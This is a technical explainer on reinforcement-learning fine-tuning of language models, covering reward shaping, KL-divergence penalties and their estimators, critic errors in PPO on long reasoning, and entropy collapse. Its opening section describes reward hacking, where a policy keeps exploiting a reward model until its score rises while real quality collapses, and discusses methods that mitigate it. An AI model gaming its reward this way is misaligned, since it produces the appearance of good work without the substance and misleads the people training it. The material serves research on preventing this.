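Over-optimisation can lead to collapse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four models with ordinary PPO on the same dialogue data. With the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the reward score kept rising after about 10,000 steps, but the win rate (the share of responses that a judge preferred to the supervised model's) slowly fell. The 9-billion-parameter version was over-optimised between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps, after which its score collapsed and its win rate dropped to zero. Llama 3.1 8B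 followed a similar course, but Qwen3 4B improved gradually throughout.

Reward shaping means transforming the score before training on it. Fu and colleagues proposed a method they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

r_shaped = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

Here y_ref is the reference model's response to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Subtracting the reference score removes the prompt's arbitrary offset. Applying σ to the difference gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 3 gives 0.95 and a difference of 6 gives 0.998, so the policy gains less and less from raising the score further.

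They compared this with other treatments by training the smaller Gemma model on about 33,000 examples from another dataset. The win rates in the next table are against the supervised model and corrected for length, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. MT-Bench tests conversation over two turns.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
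| None | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping at one running standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The failure of running normalisation and clipping fits what Zheng and colleagues saw, since the policy kept exploiting the scorer in both studies. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum probably did better because the range between them can only widen, so each extra point of score adds less and less to the rescaled reward.

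That also makes the drift penalty relatively stronger, which may explain much of the benefit. All the methods used a β of only 0.005. The sigmoid is never steeper than 0.25, so PAR acts like a β of at least 0.02 on the original scale. This effective β grows with the score, reaching about 0.11 at a lead of 3 and about 2 at a lead of 6. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in ordinary PPO lowered the score and improved the win rate. A fixed ceiling on the reward did the same. A baseline with a well-tuned β would therefore be a harder test for PAR than one with 0.005.

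They also argue for bounding the reward because large rewards make the critic's target more variable. Their theorem limits the variance of the discounted return to 1/(1 − γ)², but with their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, which is very loose. Their experiments are better evidence, because the critic's loss was steadier with PAR, and PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

PAR did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the exact moment of stopping mattered less. The researchers could stop when the reward levelled off instead of repeatedly testing the model on outside benchmarks.

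### An adjustable drift penalty

The drift penalty was also part of the task for Ziegler and colleagues, because their labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

The researchers noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and let β adjust itself:

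e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 8 and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to give an e of 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes 35 such adjustments in a row. These small steps prevent noisy measurements from changing β sharply, but the policy can drift a long way before β is large enough to restrain it.

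*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run in which this seems to have happened. A 125-million-parameter model started with an adaptive β of 0.05, and its reward began to fall partway through training. According to the paper, the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty outweighed the score. For example, with a β of 0.05 and a divergence of 8, the penalty subtracts 0.4 points on average, while with a β of 0.1 and a divergence of 40, it subtracts 4. PPO without the penalty reached a higher reward and a much larger divergence. The comparison used only one random seed.

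Developers have largely gone back to a small, fixed β. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on fine-tuning that the TRL library has deleted its adaptive controller.

### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it is an average over every possible response. Training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas, each using the ratio u = π_ref / π for the sampled token:

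- k1 = −log u
- k2 = (log u)² / 2
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

Suppose the policy gives token A probability 0.9 and token B probability 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true divergence is 0.226.

| Estimate | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.226 | 0.54 |
| k2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.170 | 0.26 |
| k3 | 0.07 | 1.61 | 0.226 | 0.46 |

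k1 is correct on average, but a single estimate can be negative, which the true divergence never is. k2 is never negative and is less noisy than k1, but it is wrong on average. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so k3 is still correct on average. The term also tends to cancel k1's noise, and k3 is never negative.

k3 improves on k1 most when the two distributions are close. In Schulman's example with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value.

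These averages hold only for tokens sampled from the current policy, which excludes tokens left over from before an update. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a public implementation of k3, warns that with tokens from any other source, the result does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes reducing the noise by Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average.

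### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still produce the wrong gradient. PPO for language models usually subtracts the estimate from the reward, so it makes the sampled tokens more or less likely, as any reward does. GRPO adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly, treating the sampled tokens as fixed. Changing the weights alters both the estimate for a given token and how often the policy samples that token, and the true gradient of the KL divergence includes both effects.

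In the example with tokens A and B, a correct penalty should lower the log-odds of A, because the policy favours A more than the reference model does. This table gives the average push on those log-odds with β = 1. The last column summarises experiments from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average push on A's log-odds | Training of language models |
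|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | −0.16 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | +0.14 | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | −0.30 | Stable |

When k1 is added to the loss, its derivative is the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages zero over the policy's samples. The penalty therefore adds noise without limiting the policy's drift.

With k3 in the reward, the penalty on average pushes the policy away from the reference model. The penalty is 1.61 when the policy samples B and only 0.07 when it samples A, so training makes B even rarer. The penalty can also become very large. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 0.1%, the penalty for sampling that token is about 493. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw to a large error in the average gradient combined with high noise.

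With k3 in the loss, the penalty pushes the policy the right way but by the wrong amount. Shah and colleagues show that this minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, at each token. That divergence is also a sensible measure of drift, which probably explains why GRPO trains stably with k3.

Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on mathematics problems with four values of β and no critic. Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama.

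Of the two stable versions, putting k1 in the reward performed better than putting k3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training subject, and Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the correct gradient. Part of the difference may also come from the strength of the penalty. The same β can restrain the policy more when k3 is in the loss, as in the example above, and larger values of β lowered performance in these experiments.

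Where the penalty is placed also determines how normalisation affects it. If the penalty is part of the reward, dividing by a standard deviation rescales it together with the score. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, so the division rescales only the score. If the standard deviation of the rewards then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the score's influence grows tenfold relative to the penalty, even though β stays the same.

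### Training without the penalty

Many developers now leave out the drift penalty when they train models to reason. Lambert explains that rewards from a verifier are much less prone to over-optimisation than a reward model's scores, so the penalty is less necessary. The penalty also slows learning, because a model has to move away from its starting point to discover new ways to solve problems. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trains its Kimi models without a reference model, which also saves memory and computation.

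Training can go well without the drift penalty. Lambert shows a GRPO run with β set to 0, starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model OLMo 2. Over about a million episodes, the verifier's reward climbed, while the divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. He also cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the original policy, even without a constraint to keep it close.

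The penalty is more necessary when the training data are out of date. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on number puzzles, running generation and training in parallel with several long delays between the two. With a β of only 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty. One likely reason is that a policy held close to a fixed reference model also stays closer to its own recent versions, which generated the data.

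Lambert and his co-authors faced the same trade-off with TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Their runs were more unstable when an agent took more than ten turns, and the problem was absent below five. On long tasks, the policy has more time to change while an episode is still running, and more small differences between the sampling and training software accumulate. Lambert concludes that drift from the policy that generated the data, rather than from the original model, now breaks such runs.

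## How do errors in the value function make PPO collapse?

Every policy update leaves the critic's value estimates slightly out of date, and their errors carry over directly into the advantages. On tasks that need long answers, an inaccurate critic can make training collapse almost as soon as it begins.

### Why text is hard for a critic

For a 10,000-token response, the critic makes 10,000 estimates but usually has only one reward to learn from. If that final reward is the target, it is the same at every position. Neighbouring positions also differ by only one token, so the response provides much less information than 10,000 separate examples would. The target is also noisy, because a half-finished solution that succeeds half the time should be valued at 0.5, but each target is either 0 or 1.

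The values a critic should predict can change a great deal during a run. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason. Among its responses of more than 24,000 tokens, only 5.0% were correct at the start, but 61.8% were correct after 1,600 gradient steps. A critic that had learned to predict failure for such long responses would later have been badly wrong.

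### How the error reaches the policy

Suppose the critic's estimate at step t is the true value plus an error eₜ. With γ = 1, GAE passes this much error into the advantage:

error in Âₜ = −eₜ + (1 − λ)(eₜ₊₁ + λeₜ₊₂ + λ²eₜ₊₃ + …)

The first term is the error at the current position. It is the same whichever token the policy picks next, so, like any poor baseline, it adds noise without changing the average update. The rest is a weighted average of the errors at later positions, mostly over the next 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or 20 tokens when λ = 0.95. Those later errors can depend on which token the policy picked, so they can push the policy in the wrong direction on average. Setting λ = 1 removes them from the estimate.

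A value-function error that is the same at every token mostly cancels in the middle of a response, but not at the end, where no later estimates offset it.

### A critic copied from a reward model

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, applied ordinary PPO to mathematics problems that take a long chain of reasoning. Responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell too. The verifier checked only the final answer, so the reward did not favour short responses. The researchers traced the problem to the critic's starting weights.

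Developers often start the critic from the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did. But a reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished text a low score, and the earlier the text breaks off, the lower the score. A critic with the same weights therefore gives estimates that rise as the response goes on. GAE treats each increase as a positive temporal-difference error and adds these errors to the advantages. If the estimates rise steadily by 0.4 over the first 100 tokens and then level off, the rise adds about 0.08 to the first token's advantage at λ = 0.95, and nothing to the advantages of tokens after it.

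Yuan and colleagues measured higher advantages for earlier tokens and concluded that this made the policy favour those tokens and write shorter responses. The higher advantages can't be the whole explanation, because an increase shared by every possible next token has no effect on the average update. The damage probably comes from how the advantage of stopping compares with that of continuing.

Suppose an unfinished solution would succeed 50% of the time if the policy kept reasoning, as it nearly always does, and 30% of the time if it answered immediately. A critic copied from the reward model estimates a value of 0.1 at this point and for the next few hundred tokens. The table shows the average advantage of continuing to reason and of answering immediately.

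| Choice | Chance of success | Accurate critic | Copied critic, λ = 0.95 | Copied critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Answer now | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With λ = 0.95, the advantage of continuing depends on the critic's low estimates for the next few tokens, while an immediate answer earns the real reward. Training therefore favours answering immediately, even though continuing is better. With λ = 1, continuing has the higher advantage again.

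### A final reward that fades

The second failure Yuan and colleagues identified affects the critic's training. With λ = 0.95, GAE gives the final reward a weight of about 0.006 at a token 100 tokens before it, and almost none at 1,000 tokens before it.

The critic's usual target, the advantage plus its earlier estimate, contains the reward with the same tiny weight. For an early token, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates for the next 20 or so tokens. Information about the result can still work its way back, since each round of training corrects positions a little further from the end. But at roughly 20 tokens per round, it would need about 500 rounds to cross a 10,000-token response, and the policy would have changed many times by then. (A critic that generalises well between positions could be faster.)

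A low λ also has less noise to remove, because a verifier gives one reward instead of the many that a robot collects.

### Value pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues proposed a remedy for each failure and called the combination value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO.

Value pretraining addresses the critic's poor starting point. Before PPO begins, the researchers freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the observed rewards. In their runs, the critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its estimates moved into the right range, and then more slowly. They think the critic learns which tokens help during the slower phase. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than for 50 or 150, and the responses no longer got shorter when PPO began.

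The other remedy uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic's target uses λ = 1, so it equals the final reward, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues argue that any critic can be used this way without adding bias. This is true of the critic's role as a baseline, but when the policy's λ is below 1, errors in its later value estimates still affect the average update.

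They trained Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. These results are for a context of about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | Policy's λ | Critic's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 1 | 34.3% |
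| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 1 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 1 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

The paper's headline result is an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but the run that scored 49.0 used twice the context. With equal contexts, the improvement is still very large, from 5.6 to 41.9. GRPO also gained from the longer context, reaching 38.9.

The paper doesn't report a run that combined a pretrained critic with λ = 0.95 for both networks, so we can't tell from it how much harm the fading reward does by itself. A follow-up from the same company provides better evidence.

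### A lambda that depends on length

In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five more changes to PPO, then removed each part of the method in turn. They also used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME 2024.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without a length-adaptive λ | 45 |

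Removing value pretraining brought back almost all of the collapse in accuracy. Removing any one of the other four parts, which do not concern the critic's accuracy, lowered the score by between 5 and 14 points. Three runs of the full recipe peaked at 60 or 61. DAPO, the best earlier method without a critic, had scored 50 on the same base model. The critic doesn't account for the whole ten-point lead, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which added about six points.

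The length-adaptive λ addresses a problem with any fixed setting. If λ = 0.95, the final reward directly influences about the last 20 tokens, which is most of a short answer but a tiny part of a long one. For a response of l tokens, Yue and colleagues set the policy's λ to:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The reward's influence now extends over about αl tokens, a fixed share of the response. Its weight in the advantage of the very first token is λ multiplied by itself about l times:

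(1 − 1/(αl))ˡ ≈ exp(−1/α)

This weight hardly depends on the length, but it depends strongly on α. VAPO uses α = 0.05, so the first token's weight is exp(−20), or about two billionths, and the final reward effectively doesn't reach the start of the response. The formula does extend the reward's reach to about 5% of the response. In a response of 10,000 tokens, that is 500 tokens instead of 20.

Later recipes chose much larger values of α. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses 0.4. S3AC uses 1.5, as does SAO, the method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026).

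| Setting | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Reward's weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Practically 0 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

The 2026 recipes thus rely much more on the observed reward and less on the critic's later estimates.

### Is λ = 1 enough?

PPO can also work on long reasoning without these additions. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported stable training with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. This supports Yuan's diagnosis, because both failures depend on a λ below 1. At λ = 1, the reward reaches every token in full, and a badly initialised critic only adds noise. However, Yue and colleagues point out that Open-Reasoner-Zero did only about as well as methods without a critic.

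The noise can also harm training. In the VC-PPO experiments, raising the policy's λ from 0.99 to 1 lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 29.4%, perhaps partly because learning was slower. But *Start Classifying* (2026), which trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, found that λ = 1 worked best for the policy. The best setting probably depends on the accuracy of the critic and the length of the responses.

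Setting λ = 1 does not guarantee stability either. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have earned nearly the full reward. With PPO and λ = 1 for both networks, the reward rose at first and then collapsed. Replacing PPO's ratio clipping with Divergence PPO, which limits the change in a token's probability, made training stable without any change to the critic, so the critic was not the main cause of this collapse.

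### Bounded estimates and raw advantages

Qi and colleagues then lowered λ to 0.99 to stress-test the method. Training became unstable again because the critic's errors now affected the average update. They added changes one at a time until training was stable.

The first change limited what the critic can predict. A critic normally ends in a linear layer that can output any number, even when the reward is always 0 or 1. If it predicts 1.5 and the response earns the maximum reward of 1, the advantage with λ = 1 is −0.5, so training discourages a correct answer. Qi and colleagues squeezed the layer's output z into the possible range with an arctangent:

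V = R_min + (R_max − R_min)(½ + arctan(z)/π)

For rewards of 0 and 1, z = 0 gives an estimate of 0.5 and z = 10 gives 0.97. The extreme predictions disappeared and the training reward approached 1.

In the next experiment, training the critic on observed rewards while keeping the policy's λ at 0.99, as VC-PPO does, made the reward steadier and learning faster.

They stopped normalising the advantages too, to avoid the large, noisy updates that Kutalev and Markoff had seen late in training. Subtracting the batch mean can also make a token's small positive advantage negative. Without normalisation, the model earned about the same training reward and generalised better to AIME 2025 problems outside the training set.

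The model learned fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but its AIME score later fell. With λ = 1, the score didn't fall, but the model learned more slowly. The length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

Larger experiments tested the new bounds and raw advantages against a critic-based baseline that already had separate lambdas, a length-adaptive λ and Divergence PPO. One of the models tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps, while the new recipe reached a much higher score. The new recipe also did better than a group-based method with 16 responses per prompt, although the two were about equal on the untuned base version of the same model. All the methods generated the same number of responses, but this comparison doesn't count the extra computation that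 a critic needs.

A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that isn't available to the policy. Giving it the reference answer sped up learning. On the small set of problems, this also made the model overfit sooner, but on a set of about 40,000 problems it also improved the AIME score.

### Why a high explained variance can mislead

Developers often monitor a critic by its explained variance:

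explained variance = 1 − Var(target − V) / Var(target)

Explained variance is 1 when the critic predicts every target exactly (apart from a possible constant offset, which the formula ignores) and 0 when it does no better than predicting a constant. In the stress test, Qi and colleagues saw explained variance rise quickly towards 1 while training was still unstable.

When λ is below 1, the critic's training target includes its own recent estimates. With λ = 0.95, the target a thousand tokens from the end consists almost entirely of those estimates. The critic can then predict its target very well even if its estimates carry no information about whether the answer will be right.

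Even a perfect critic usually has an explained variance well below 1 when measured against the observed reward, because it can't predict the policy's later random choices. Suppose that half the prompts have a 90% chance of success and the other half a 10% chance, and that these chances stay the same until the final answer. A perfect critic would explain 64% of the variance in reward, but it would explain none if every prompt had a 50% chance. The 35-billion-parameter S3AC runs ended with explained variances of 0.37 and 0.67, and both performed well.

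### Helping the critic keep up

In SAO, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems using Python code. Generation and training ran in parallel. The policy generated only one response per prompt, so there was no group of responses to compare and the baseline had to come entirely from the critic.

They gave the critic two updates for every policy update, so that it could adapt before the next advantages were computed. They also froze the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, because its unusually large gradients came mainly from those layers. They kept training the other layers, which process each token separately.

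| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The comparison in the last row is strong evidence that the critic helped, but the evidence for the individual changes is weaker. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem, and freezing the attention layers made almost no difference on BeyondAIME. The extra updates have some independent support, since after about 400 steps they led to clearly higher explained variance, measured against the observed rewards.

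The ordinary VAPO recipe collapsed after about 90 steps in the same setting. Its critic may not be the cause, because SAO also ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. Hou and colleagues also adjusted GAE for agents that use tools. GAE normally compares the critic's estimates at neighbouring tokens, but the policy doesn't write the text that a tool returns, so SAO skips that text and connects the last token of one action to the first token of the next. The developers of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training.

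### Pretraining on varied policies

A critic pretrained on the initial policy's responses gets few examples of long, correct answers before the policy starts to write them regularly, because the initial policy rarely produces them. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained the S3AC critic on responses from policies of different strengths, collected at several stages of earlier experiments. Early in training, this critic predicted rewards better than one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses, but the gap narrowed as the second critic adapted. After 1,600 steps, the policies trained with the two critics averaged 80.8 and 79.9 on seven benchmarks.

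The benefit may come partly from the amount of training data, since the first critic had five times as many responses to learn from and almost ten times as many tokens.

The S3AC team also examined the value head, the new output layer that turns a language model into a critic. It had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten critic updates. A gradient this large in the head can weaken learning in the rest of the network through gradient clipping, which is separate from PPO's ratio clipping and shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. If the head's gradient has a length of 14 and the rest of the network's has a length of 1, a threshold of 1 shrinks both by a factor of about 14, leaving the rest of the network with a very small gradient.

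Raising the clipping threshold from 1 to 10 reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was about 0.20 with either threshold and with no clipping. This may be because optimisers such as Adam mostly undo clipping that shrinks every update by a similar factor. Starting the head with smaller random weights helped more. Reducing their standard deviation from 0.01 to about 0.0005 lowered the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21.

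With several responses per prompt, the 35-billion-parameter model trained with the full S3AC recipe averaged 80.5, compared with 76.4 for a modernised GRPO. S3AC also uses the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, but without this selection the model still reached 79.0. A 397-billion-parameter model, also trained without the selection, averaged 87.3, compared with 85.1 for GRPO. With one response per prompt, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 80.9, while two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then got worse. The team did not systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds, so small differences between versions are uncertain.

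### Critics that stay flat within a response

A critic can assign higher values to easy prompts than to hard ones, yet fail to lower its estimate at the step where a solution goes wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They cut each of 64 responses at 19 points and sampled at least 128 continuations from the policy at each point. The share of successful continuations often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates hardly changed.

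Part of their explanation comes from the squared error. If every position in a response of T tokens has the same target R, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (Vₜ − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (Vₜ − V̄)²

V̄ is the average estimate over the response, and the second part of the loss penalises variation around it. This pulls the estimates within each response together, and the very similar gradients at neighbouring positions reinforce the effect. Over enough responses, the loss is still lowest at the true values, so a flat critic is not the ideal solution.

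With λ = 1, a completely flat critic gives every token in a response the same advantage, as GRPO does. PPO then uses extra compute to train a critic but still can't assign credit to individual steps.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth near the end of long ones. On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 37.6 to 45.6, compared with 39.3 for GRPO. With 8 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, from 48.5 to 50.5. When the three points were chosen at random, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6, no better than with ordinary PPO. The placement of the points therefore matters, for reasons that the penalty on variation doesn't explain.

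### Other kinds of critic

*Start Classifying* keeps PPO's policy update but changes how the critic learns. The critic predicts a probability distribution over 101 possible values rather than a single number, and uses the distribution's average as its estimate. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9 to 18.7. A version with only two categories, success and failure, scored 15.5, so classification alone isn't sufficient.

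On AIME 2024 problems, the ordinary critic gave failed responses an average advantage of −0.60 and successful ones +0.23, while the classification critic gave about −0.46 and +0.46. Lopsided averages can be correct, although the paper presents the more balanced ones as a benefit. An accurate critic's advantages average zero across all responses, so −0.60 and +0.23 would be right if about 72% succeeded. Better evidence comes from comparing the critics' value estimates with the results of 256 continuations from each unfinished solution. By this measure, the classification critic's errors were smaller overall, and much smaller where success was unlikely.

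Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the usual critic does too little computation. It must judge an unfinished solution in a single pass through the network, and some value functions may need more steps than that. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the same fixed policy, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate. The S3AC team did get a lower loss from a 397-billion-parameter critic than from a 35-billion-parameter one, but it also used more data.

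Shan's alternative is a generative critic, a language model that reasons in writing about the unfinished solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. Its error fell steadily as the model grew. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a better policy is more likely to finish the same solution correctly. After training with this critic, an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 51.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

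VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the learned critic with sampling. It returns to intermediate points in a response, samples several new continuations from each, and uses their average reward as the value of that point. The estimates have no systematic error, but reducing their noise requires more samples. Li and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation when responses are long. In their own measurements, sampling 128 continuations from each of 19 points required 2,432 extra rollouts for a single response.

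Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, sometimes replace the final reward with the critic's score. Their method records the critic's error on each problem. Where the error is low, the policy writes only a 10,000-token piece of a response that could run to 50,000 tokens, and the critic scores the result. Otherwise, the policy finishes the response and receives the real reward. On olympiad proofs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% while using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. Without the check on the critic's accuracy, the model stopped improving early.

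## Why does the model stop exploring?

Better advantage estimates help only if the policy keeps trying different things. In many runs it soon stops doing so. Its probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, and repeated attempts at the same problem come out nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse. (The image generators that settled on a single style had a similar problem.)

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. They calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position in the sampled responses and averaged the results. The runs lasted 2,400 gradient steps, but on average 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first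 200. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

Entropy is spread unevenly across a text, which the average doesn't show. Most tokens are close to certain even before reinforcement learning. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of positions where the most likely token had less than 90% of the probability fell from 22% before reinforcement learning to 8% after 360 steps. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy is higher at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (2026) attributes the collapse in entropy to early overconfidence at a small number of such decision points.

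The amount of supervised training beforehand also matters. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares a model that had made one pass over its supervised data with one that had made 5.8. Ten steps into GRPO, the one-pass model's token entropy was 4.3 times the other's, and reinforcement learning widened the gap to 12.3 times by step 400.

### How identical answers remove the learning signal

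GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. If each response succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight in a group get the same result is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.8% when p = 0.5, 43% when p = 0.9 and 92% when p = 0.99.

Reduced exploration does harm on problems where the policy's most likely approach is wrong. Suppose a better approach has a probability of 1%. A group of 16 responses then includes it about 15% of the time, and training on each success raises its probability. If its probability falls to 0.01%, only about one group in 600 includes it. A critic doesn't solve this, because an accurate critic predicts the usual failure, which then gets an advantage near zero.

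According to *STARE* (2026), raising the sampling temperature, which makes the sampler choose unlikely tokens more often, only delays the collapse.

### The covariance account

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy by asking which tokens training makes more likely. A language model computes a number z(a), called a logit, for every token a. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. If H is the entropy, raising one token's logit slightly changes H at the rate −π(a)(log π(a) + H). This rate is negative for tokens that are already likely and positive for rare ones. Adding up the effects of small changes Δz(a) to all the logits gives:

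ΔH ≈ −Σₐ π(a)(log π(a) + H) Δz(a) = −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) )

The covariance, taken over tokens drawn from the policy, is positive when the likelier tokens get the larger increases.

The next step is to relate Δz to the advantages. *CE-GPPO* (2025) works this out for an idealised policy whose logits can each change independently. A policy gradient step with learning rate η changes a token's logit by η π(a)A(a). The natural policy gradient, a variant that allows for how strongly each weight affects the probabilities, changes it by ηA(a), which gives a simpler formula:

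ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), A(a) )

Suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so its entropy is 0.325. If the likely token earns a reward of 1 and the rare one 0, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance is 0.198. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.020, and the exact fall is 0.019. If the rare token earns the reward instead, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises by 0.020.

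| Token | Advantage | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Positive | Falls |
| Rare | Negative | Falls |
| Rare | Positive | Rises |
| Likely | Negative | Rises |

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance was high early in training, then declined but stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. They infer that the pretrained models' confidence was well calibrated at the start, meaning that when a model strongly preferred a token, it was usually right.

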